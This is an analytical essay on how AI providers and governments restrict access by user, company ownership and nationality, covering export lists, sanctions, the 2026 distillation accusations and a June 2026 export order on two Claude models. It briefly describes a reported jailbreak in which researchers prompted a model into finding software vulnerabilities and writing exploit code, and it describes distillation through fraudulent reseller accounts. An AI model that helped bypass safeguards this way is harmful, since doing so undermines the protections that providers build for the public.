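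Suspected weapons work is the most difficult case. Critics of a 50% standard could reasonably ask why someone who is 30% likely to be developing a pathogen should have any access. Blocking biology answers removes most of the danger from most such users, but not from all of them. The Russian purchasing case, for example, involved only documents and supplier searches, which any general-purpose model can help with. Where the remaining functions would help a weapons programme, the provider should extend the suspension and review it regularly. Others would argue that 50% is too low for such a serious accusation. That argument is stronger when it is applied to what the provider tells other people. The provider should think the accusation highly probable before it names someone to other companies as a weapons developer, because it can't easily retract the claim.

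### Researchers whose work looks like misuse

Low thresholds are hardest on security researchers and biologists, because their ordinary work sets off the same alarms as misuse.

In security, the target is usually the best way to tell attackers from legitimate researchers. Anthropic investigated a group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, that included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. The group looked for unknown flaws in security products and tested them in its own laboratory. Legitimate researchers do the same, so this work alone would have been a poor basis for a ban. But the group also took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

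Professional credentials are less reliable. One extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into. An investigator should ask who owned the system, whether the owner had agreed to the test and what happened to any data. A real tester can often answer the first two with one document.

In biology cases, there is no system owner who could confirm that the work was permitted, and any harm may be years away. In its September report, Anthropic describes five such cases but withholds the institutions, the countries and some scientific details. It says the people involved are working scientists and that it does "not assert that they intended harm". One of them spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain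 early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain.

That researcher connected through American servers and used a private email service with an automatically generated username. Anthropic took this as a sign that such researchers know they need to hide their identity. But anyone in an unsupported region has to disguise their location to use Claude, so the disguise is good evidence that the researcher broke the region rule, though only weak evidence of anything worse. Another researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. A weapons programme would do that, but a scientist protecting unpublished results might too.

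Anthropic banned the accounts in the two cases involving venoms and toxins for evading its regional restrictions, and the bans were probably correct under that rule. The cases shouldn't count as confirmed weapons work, although they appear in a chapter on biological misuse. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

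Anthropic reasonably argues that obvious malice often comes from amateurs and that capable offenders hide their purpose. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom did not know what their work was for. But if openly harmful requests count against a user and innocent-looking ones count as concealment, nothing the user does could clear them. Investigators need evidence that would be less common if the user were innocent, such as a false affiliation or a hidden military customer.

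A provider that suspects a biologist in a supported country should start by blocking the sensitive biology and asking about the person's institution, funding and safety approvals. If the answers check out, it could then offer trusted access. Asking warns a real offender, but the warning does less harm than it would in a police investigation because the dangerous capability is already blocked. A scientist who can't provide institutional papers should still keep the ordinary service. The case for a full ban becomes strong if the answers prove false, or if the same work reappears on another account after the provider has blocked it.

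## Restricting organisations and their affiliates

Investigators sometimes trace misuse to a company rather than a lone user. The provider then has to decide whether to ban all its employees and whether to ban the companies it owns. Governments have faced both decisions for decades, mostly while trying to keep weapons technology and money away from foreign organisations they distrust.

### How the Entity List works

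The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes, people and some addresses. Anyone who wants to send a listed party the goods, software or technology covered by its entry needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, started the list in 1997 to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and later widened it to national security and foreign policy generally. Each entry also includes a policy for reviewing licence applications. Officials presume a refusal for some parties, which comes close to a ban, and decide case by case for others.

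BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires officials to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard of proof looks low, because the US Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in 1968 to describe the evidence that justifies a brief police stop. However, "reasonable cause" often means something closer to the standard for an arrest.

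The regulation's examples include supporting terrorism, supplying weapons and obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials visit a buyer to see what happened to an export. Officials can list a company that has done nothing wrong because its government keeps refusing to arrange the visit, which the company may be unable to change. BIS (2008) explained in the rule that introduced the test that the activity doesn't have to involve American exports.

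A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which parties are listed. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, it can add a party by majority vote, which takes three votes when four departments are voting. Removing a party or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote, so any one department can block either.

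The difference matters a good deal when a listing is a mistake. Suppose each of the four departments has a 90% chance of recognising the mistake, independently of the others. All four would recognise it 66% of the time (0.9⁴), while at least three would do so 95% of the time. In practice the departments share information, so their errors probably coincide more often than if they were independent. A department that loses the vote, unlike the listed company, can take the case to two higher committees and finally to the president, so a single objector can be overruled.

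One reason to make removal harder is that a buyer can keep sensitive technology it receives after a mistaken removal, whereas officials can still correct a mistaken refusal. That reasoning assumes the original listing was sound, but officials made the listing without hearing the company's side. A company usually learns of its listing from the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. There is a fair reason for this secrecy, since advance notice would let the company stockpile. However, BIS does give notice and a chance to respond before it extends a denial order, a separate penalty that removes export privileges, to a related company.

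A listed company can petition the committee in writing to remove or modify its entry. BIS estimates that preparing a petition takes 15 hours, which seems too low for a company that has not seen the full accusation it must disprove. The departments vote within 30 days of receiving the petition unless they all agree to wait. The reply must state the decision and that it is final. The procedure does not require the committee to explain a refusal, and BIS's ordinary appeals process does not apply.

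### Treasury's sanctions list

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a harsher list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party and, with few exceptions, may not deal with that party. A Chinese laboratory on the Entity List can still keep an American bank account, but one on OFAC's list can't use the money in its account without permission.

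OFAC also lists parties without a prior hearing, because a warning would give them time to move their money. Its removal procedure is somewhat better than Commerce's. A listed party can argue that the evidence was insufficient or that circumstances have changed. It can also propose remedies, such as reorganising the company or having particular people resign, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. OFAC may refuse to meet the party but must send a written decision.

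The party can also ask OFAC for a "courtesy document", a list of the unclassified sources behind the decision. The online portal for these requests dates from June 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*. A list of sources is less useful than the evidence itself, and Allen (2024) calls the imbalance between OFAC and the parties it lists an "information disparity dilemma". But if the list shows that the case against a company came from three newspaper articles, for example, the company knows what it has to rebut.

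### The 50% rules

A listing is easy to evade if it covers only the named company. Until September 2025, the Entity List applied to a listed company's branches in the same country but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS had listed those too. A listed company could therefore order through a new subsidiary. In *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS complains of having to publish rule after rule to add such firms.

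OFAC avoids this by treating a company as blocked whenever blocked parties own at least half of it, directly or through other companies. Its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) added that blocked owners' shares count together. BIS adopted the same test for the Entity List in its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025.

Suppose a listed firm, A, owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C. Only 36% of C's profits (0.6 × 0.6) ultimately belong to A, but the rule still covers C because officials apply the test one link at a time. The restrictions extend to B because A owns at least half of it, and then to C because B owns at least half of C. Officials apply the test this way because A can outvote B's other owners, and B can outvote C's, so A can decide what C buys. With four links of 51% each, A could still control the last company, though only about 7% of its profits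 would belong to A.

Suppose two listed firms each own 25% of a company and an unlisted firm owns the rest. The listed firms' combined share is 50%, so the company is covered, though neither could control it alone and the two may be competitors. If one of them sells one percentage point to an unlisted buyer, the company is no longer covered.

The test can also miss companies that a listed party heavily influences. If A owns 49% of D, and D owns all of E, then neither D nor E is covered, even though A's 49% economic share of E is larger than its 36% share of C. BIS asks exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign and investigate further. It can also list such a company individually.

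Exporters have to find out who owns their customers and are liable even for innocent mistakes. If they know that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't determine how much, they must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption. Under the Affiliates Rule, a subsidiary could ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's listing. BIS expected only about 30 such requests a year.

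The rule lasted six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, under a trade deal with China, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* by Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025). It would have returned automatically a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until January 10, 2027. The day the extension appeared, China said it would keep its own export controls on 16 American organisations suspended for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). OFAC's 50% rule still applies to OFAC's own sanctions list.

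BIS had justified the Affiliates Rule by arguing that the old approach did not adequately protect national security. Nothing about the subsidiaries had changed when the rule was suspended six weeks later. The United States may have gained enough in return to justify the suspension, but the episode shows that whether these controls cover a company can depend on a negotiation in which the company has no part.

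### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic announced a similar rule in September 2025, a few weeks before BIS did. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes organisations controlled through ownership from regions where Claude is unavailable, such as China, wherever they operate, including any "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, though Anthropic's terms already excluded customers inside the country. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), the change could affect hundreds of millions in revenue.

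Anthropic's main reasons for the rule were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad could use Claude to help its parent build military applications or train a rival model. The rule depends on who owns the customer, whereas the test in the US order of June 2026 was the nationality of the customer's staff.

BIS and OFAC first decide that a particular organisation is a danger and then extend the restriction to what it owns. The largest difference in Anthropic's policy is that it starts with every company headquartered in an unsupported region. Volvo Cars, for example, is a Swedish carmaker whose majority owner, Geely, is headquartered in Hangzhou. Under the announcement's wording, a Volvo engineer in Gothenburg can't use Claude at work, though nobody has accused the company of being a danger. The announcement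 also offers no way for a subsidiary to show that it is independent of its parent.

The ownership calculations can also differ. In this table, the listed firms from the earlier examples are also Chinese companies, and all other companies and owners are based in supported countries.

| Ownership | Economic share | OFAC's rule and the suspended Affiliates Rule | Anthropic's 50% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
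| A owns 60% of B, which owns 60% of C | 36% of C | C is covered | Covered if each link counts separately, not if the shares are multiplied |
| Two firms own 25% each | 50% | Covered | Not covered, because 50% is not more than 50% |
| A owns 49% of D, which owns all of E | 49% of E | D and E are not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to calculate indirect ownership. Its broader wording about control could cover any company in the table. This makes the rule harder to evade by selling a few shares, but harder for customers to apply. The rule is also difficult to enforce because Anthropic doesn't ask who a company's beneficial owners are in its published business checks.

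The US government has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach in one area, the control of advanced chips in data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, that requires a licence for such chips if the data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Like Anthropic's approach, the rule doesn't require evidence against the individual customer. BIS filed it a week after extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

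A rule of this kind is easy to apply, and a company can't evade it by setting up a new subsidiary, whereas a list of named companies is always out of date. The burden falls on companies like Volvo. Anthropic could reduce it by adopting the one part of the Affiliates Rule it left out, a right to ask for an exclusion. It might grant one to a subsidiary that runs its own computer systems and agrees to let Anthropic monitor its use.

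### The distillation cases of 2026

Anthropic made its most detailed accusations against named companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026). It reported that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cited for the attribution |
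|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Details attached to the requests, which it traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use | Request details that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request details, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

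The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which an enthusiastic programmer could reach in a few weeks. The stronger evidence of distillation was that hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their traffic. DeepSeek's share was only about 1% of the exchanges but still not trivial, since the company's own paper on R1, its best-known reasoning model, describes a training stage that used about 800,000 examples.

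Some of the other evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but an ordinary business that wanted the best version available would also do this. DeepSeek's requests for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders are stronger evidence of copying, because few other customers would need such answers in bulk.

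Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that industry partners had corroborated some of them. It said it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. But the post gives totals and describes methods without including the underlying records, so outsiders can assess the reasoning but not check the facts.

These companies were already barred from using Claude because of where they are based, so the accusations gave Anthropic no new power to exclude them, though they helped it warn others. The bar was hard to enforce because the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the distillers' requests with other customers' traffic. Closing such a network also cuts off the other customers. Many of them may be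 evading the region rule too, but a student in a supported country who bought a cheap subscription may not know that the seller was unauthorised.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, made a similar accusation in April, but argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last. In a joint advisory in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

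The advisory recommends precautions to American companies but is not a listing, so naming a company in it does not create a licence requirement. Commerce had put Z.AI, then usually called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, on the separate allegation that it was helping to modernise China's military. The advisory could still have some of a listing's effects on the other companies, because a cloud company that reads it will probably scrutinise any customer connected to them. The advisory has no petition procedure.

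Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation in September 2025, in material published with its R1 paper in the journal *Nature*. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used in training would have included some AI-written text. The US agencies claim that DeepSeek ran distillation campaigns to train R1.

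The defence that distillation is standard has some merit. Anthropic and the US agencies both call it a legitimate technique, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where illicit distillation ends and ordinary industry practice begins. But the defence doesn't address the alleged use of false accounts, which would break the rules whatever the output was for. Nobody outside the companies and the agencies can say with much confidence how far each of the six went, but for the three that Anthropic described, large-scale distillation is the most plausible explanation.

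### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Evidence against a customer sometimes comes from outside because the provider has promised not to look at the customer's data. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from across Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

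A few months earlier, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it hired a law firm and began another review. Staff examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, without opening the customer's files.

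On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI services for one of the ministry's units, which Smith did not name. It told the ministry about the decision and continued to supply it with cybersecurity services.

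Several features of this decision are worth copying. Microsoft treated the press reports as a reason to investigate, checked them against records it could lawfully read, and restricted the unit and services involved rather than the whole ministry. It also told the customer and the public which rule it was applying. But Microsoft published no detailed findings, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the reporting it failed to confirm.

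The restriction may have achieved little. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. A news report alerts the customer at the same time as the provider. Microsoft could have suspended the storage account while it investigated, though doing that to a military customer in wartime based on a news report would have been a serious step. Relying on journalists also means missing some customers, because reporters investigate armies in the news more often than obscure contractors, and their stories depend on which documents employees leak.

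### When one employee's conduct cuts off a company

A provider can unintentionally restrict a whole company when its controls apply at the level of the organisation. Under OpenAI's safety checks, for example, an organisation can lose access to a model because one employee repeatedly made high-risk requests through a shared API account. Any product that depends on that model then stops working, even for users who had no part in the requests.

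The more employees a company has, the more likely it is that at least one of them will do something that justifies a ban. Suppose that each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, independently of colleagues. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 0.5% at a company with 50 employees and 39% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) at one with 5,000. A provider that banned the whole organisation after one serious offence would therefore punish companies mainly for their size.

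The employer also matters because it hired the employee, holds the contract with the provider, and may be the only party able to identify who sent a request. If the provider could ban only individuals, a dishonest company could keep assigning the work to someone new. The threat of losing access also encourages companies to give each worker a separate login and cancel stolen keys.

Whether to restrict a company over an employee's misuse should depend on whether the employee acted for the company. American courts apply a similar test, generally holding employers responsible for harm that employees cause within the scope of their jobs. An employer is usually liable if a delivery driver hits a pedestrian on the delivery route, but usually not if the driver takes the van to commit a robbery at the weekend. For an AI account, the useful evidence would be who benefited from the work, whether managers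 asked for it, and whether it continued after a warning.

DeepSeek's case shows why this evidence is necessary. Tracing requests to researchers does not by itself show that their employer was responsible, because researchers also try out rival models at home. Shared payments and synchronised traffic across many accounts make it unlikely that the researchers were just curious. If Anthropic had found only two researchers using personal accounts, it should have treated each as an individual violation.

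When the company was not involved in an employee's misuse, the provider can usually block that employee's login or key and ask the company to investigate. The provider may have to suspend the whole organisation if it can't tell which user is responsible and the danger is immediate. The company could regain access by removing the employee's permissions, replacing its keys and explaining what it had changed. This process could be modelled on OFAC's removal procedure, which lets a sanctioned business propose that a director resign.

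### What courts have required

Courts in the United States and Europe have reviewed listings and similar decisions in three well-known cases. The rulings do not bind private AI providers, but they show what judges expect of a decision-maker who relies on secret evidence about an organisation.

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon near a US Navy training area in 2012. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. Ralls had given officials its own account of the purchase but never saw the evidence against it. In 2014, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process, and that the company was entitled to notice of the decision, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The court did not require the government to disclose classified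 material or question the president's judgement about the danger.

In January 2021, the Defense Department designated Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as linked to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a Chinese state award for entrepreneurs that its founder had received. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, and many ordinary phone companies work on 5G. In March, a federal judge found that the evidence probably fell short of the legal test and blocked the designation. In May, the department agreed to remove the designation.

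The department relied on two facts that were true of the company but nearly as likely to be true of an innocent one. An investigator makes the same mistake by treating a VPN as proof of an attack.

**Kadi (2008 and 2013).** The United Nations put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with al-Qaeda in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets without giving him the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the measure in 2008. It held that officials need not warn someone before first freezing their assets, because the freeze has to be a surprise to work, but that they must give their reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. The EU relisted Kadi after sending him a short summary of the UN's reasons. In 2013 the court ruled for him again, finding that the EU had produced no evidence for the allegations it relied on. It said judges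 must check that at least one reason is detailed enough and has a solid factual basis, and must normally see the evidence themselves even if it is too sensitive to show the listed person.

The Entity List would struggle to meet these standards. It gives a listed company no right to the unclassified evidence, and no court routinely checks the reasons. American law mostly permits this. Ralls won because it owned property in the United States, whereas a listing takes nothing directly from a foreign company but stops others from supplying it. Xiaomi relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges review whether an agency acted reasonably, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from that review. In 2022, a federal appeals court therefore applied a much narrower test when it refused to block the listing of Changji Esquel, a textile company listed over alleged forced labour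 in Xinjiang. OFAC does better, because its courtesy documents identify the unclassified sources and courts can review its decisions under the ordinary standard, though they defer heavily to the agency.

The European ruling suggests the most useful standard for distillation bans. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the request details that let it identify DeepSeek's researchers, but an independent reviewer could examine the records in confidence. If the records match Anthropic's description, they would probably satisfy the test that the Defense Department failed to meet in its case against Xiaomi.

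A provider can ban a company because of who owns it without relying on secret evidence. It can tell the customer the owner's name, the percentage owned and the source of that figure. If the owner has since sold the shares, a single document can prove it.

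## Restricting countries and nationalities

The four ways to tie a customer to a country are ownership, current location, residence and passport. These can link the same customer to different countries, although people often treat them as one question.

### Four tests for one customer

Suppose a provider serves New Zealand but not Russia. One of its customers is a Russian citizen who lives in Auckland on a temporary visa and works for a local software company.

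| Test | At home in Auckland | Visiting parents in Moscow | In Auckland, after a Moscow company buys the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current location | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Residence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Citizenship | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Employer's ownership | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded, at least at work |

A New Zealander on holiday in Moscow would also lose access under the location test. The ownership test means the programmer can lose access because someone they don't know sold shares.

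A provider needs different evidence to establish a user's location, residence and citizenship. An IP address suggests where a device is, but a VPN can disguise that location. A visa or a lease is good evidence of residence. A passport proves citizenship, though someone with two passports can choose which to show. A driving licence, which Anthropic also accepts in its identity checks, usually doesn't show citizenship.

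Anthropic's published rules restrict access by location and employer. A help page limits the Claude app to customers "physically located" in a supported region. According to *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026), by the independent Russian news site Meduza, the full Supported Regions Policy excludes people in unsupported regions, companies registered there and their employees anywhere in the world, and companies in which people or organisations from those regions hold a controlling stake. Meduza was correcting reports that Anthropic would start excluding Russian companies' employees abroad on November 12. It found that the list of countries had not changed since May.

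Some of the wording is still hard to apply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the employer rule as covering organisations and doesn't mention their staff, so someone in Auckland who works remotely for a Moscow firm can't easily tell whether a private account is allowed. The programmer would have a similar problem after starting a company, because Meduza refers to owners "from" an unsupported region, which could include any Russian citizen, while EconoTimes refers to owners who are in one.

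### Why providers publish country lists

Anthropic gives "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as its reasons for excluding regions.

Sanctions create part of the legal risk, because the US government can fine a company for serving an embargoed territory even if the company didn't mean to. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to settle US claims over sales to sanctioned parties and to customers in places including Crimea, Cuba, Iran and Syria. Many of the sales went through resellers, and Microsoft often didn't know who the final customer was.

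Local regulation can also keep a provider out of a country, so a provider that doesn't support a country doesn't necessarily distrust the people there. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Anthropic did not open its Claude app to the European Union until May 2024. China requires public chatbots to follow political content rules that an American provider may be unwilling to accept.

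The security argument is mostly about companies that an authoritarian government can compel to cooperate.

These reasons support different tests. Local regulation and most embargoes depend on where the customer is or lives, and the security argument depends on who controls the customer's employer. None of them gives a provider much reason to exclude a Russian who has moved to Auckland. The best argument for considering nationality is that a government can pressure citizens abroad through their relatives at home. That risk is serious for someone who works in a weapons laboratory, but it matters much less for a chatbot subscriber, because a government that wants an ordinary account has easier ways to get one. Even the US embargo on Cuba, which covers Cuban citizens abroad, exempts those who have settled permanently elsewhere.

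Country lists miss many of the people they are meant to exclude. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported in September 2025 that some people in China use VPNs to reach ChatGPT and Claude, although neither is offered there. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude bans, reports that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that would be $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. TMTPost attributes a considerable part of this to Chinese users, but the figure covers every kind of violation, so the share from people evading country restrictions could be much smaller.

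The same article describes a user in mainland China who had kept an account for over a year. At first he wrote to Claude only in English to avoid notice. Anthropic eventually banned him because its system classified him as under 18. If he was an adult, the ban was wrongful, even though he had been breaking the region rule all along.

The lists also exclude people who pose no risk, such as a medical student in Shanghai or an opposition journalist in Moscow. People who obey the rule lose the most, since a determined offender can get around it with a VPN for a few dollars a month. The main advantages of a country list are that it is easy to apply and that anyone can read it in advance. Both disappear if the provider enforces something other than the published list.

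### The order of June 12, 2026

Governments can impose broader restrictions than providers choose themselves. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

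Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter required a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer either model. It covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said this included the company's own foreign employees. Non-compliance carried financial and civil penalties.

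The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. It had begun asking some users for ID in April, but most customers had not been asked, and those who had shown a driving licence had not proved their citizenship.

Export controls can apply inside the United States because of a doctrine called the deemed export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a Brazilian colleague there, US law treats that as an export to Brazil. The law normally counts permanent residents as Americans for this purpose, but Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", which in ordinary usage would include them.

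Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that the duty could extend to a customer's own software. A company might break the rules if an internal tool passed a foreign contractor's question to Fable 5, even if the contractor had no Claude account.

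The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to one company, without first publishing a rule. It did this to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 over sales to China. It was less clear that the department could legally do the same for a chatbot, because users receive only the model's answers, not the model. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the department had said that selling remote computing power was not in itself an export. Anthropic complied with the order, and the government withdrew it within three weeks, so the episode did little to settle the legal question.

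### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

The official told Axios that the department acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (found a way round its safeguards). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers about Fable 5. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, a small, older Anthropic model.

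If those results are right, a foreign attacker excluded from Fable 5 could have got the same help from a Chinese model, so the Amazon report was a poor basis for the order. But the results come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and its post doesn't reproduce the Amazon report. The tests also don't show whether the same technique could have extracted something more dangerous. Anthropic argued that it could not, because the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked as a safety margin. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

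### How access returned

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of blocking more harmless coding requests. It also announced four commitments:

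- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards for testing;
- to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier providers.

Anthropic didn't say whether the government had made these a condition of lifting the order. None of them concerns users' nationality. The company fixed the reported weakness by changing the safeguard for all users, which suggests that nationality had little to do with the problem.

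### How badly the order fitted its target

According to Bove, the government feared that hostile actors would bypass the safeguards. The order excluded about 96% of the world's population, and the shutdown then cut off Americans too. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model.

Nationality would have been a weak predictor of who was planning an attack, even if Anthropic could have checked it perfectly. Suppose a model has 200 million users, 80% of them foreign, and 2,000 of these users plan serious attacks, 90% of them foreign. Excluding foreigners would remove 1,800 attackers and almost 160 million other people, and leave 200 attackers with access. About 1 in 89,000 foreign users is an attacker, compared with 1 in 100,000 of all users, so knowing that a user is foreign barely changes the provider's estimate of the risk.

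A defender of the order could argue that who the attackers are matters more than how many there are. American police can arrest an American hacker but not a Russian intelligence officer, and a hostile state could do far more damage than a lone criminal. This is a good reason to treat some foreign users differently, but it doesn't explain why the order covered Canadians or Anthropic's own engineers, when the government could have named the countries it was worried about. A capable state could also get around a passport rule by using a stolen American identity, as North Korean workers have done to get hired.

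The administration may have wanted a pause rather than a restriction by nationality. It had already asked for a pause, and got one through a rule that Anthropic could obey only by switching the models off. An open order to suspend the models for everyone would have matched that aim better, but export-control law is designed to restrict foreigners. If so, the rule fit its aim poorly because of the legal tool the administration chose. A short general suspension would also have been easier to defend, since it would have treated users alike while officials examined the evidence.

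Cutting off defenders also created security risks. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities before attackers gained similar tools. She also warned that security teams employ many foreign citizens, so a nationality rule could split teams and slow repairs. Employers that sort staff by nationality to comply also risk being accused of discrimination. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers.

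The order gave Anthropic no time to prepare, and the letter didn't give specific details of the security concern. When the company published its statement that night, it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Anthropic could apply for licences, but a customer in Lyon who lost access had nobody to appeal to, because Anthropic could not change the order and the Commerce Department had no dealings with the customer. The courts would probably have been little help even to Anthropic, because they can review export-control decisions only narrowly.

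Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argues that the company shared responsibility for any overreaction because it had lobbied harder than anyone for officials to take AI's dangers seriously. He also points out that if the government applied the same rule to every laboratory, developing frontier models could become unprofitable or even illegal, because so many of the people who build them are foreign.

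### The Russian passport complaints

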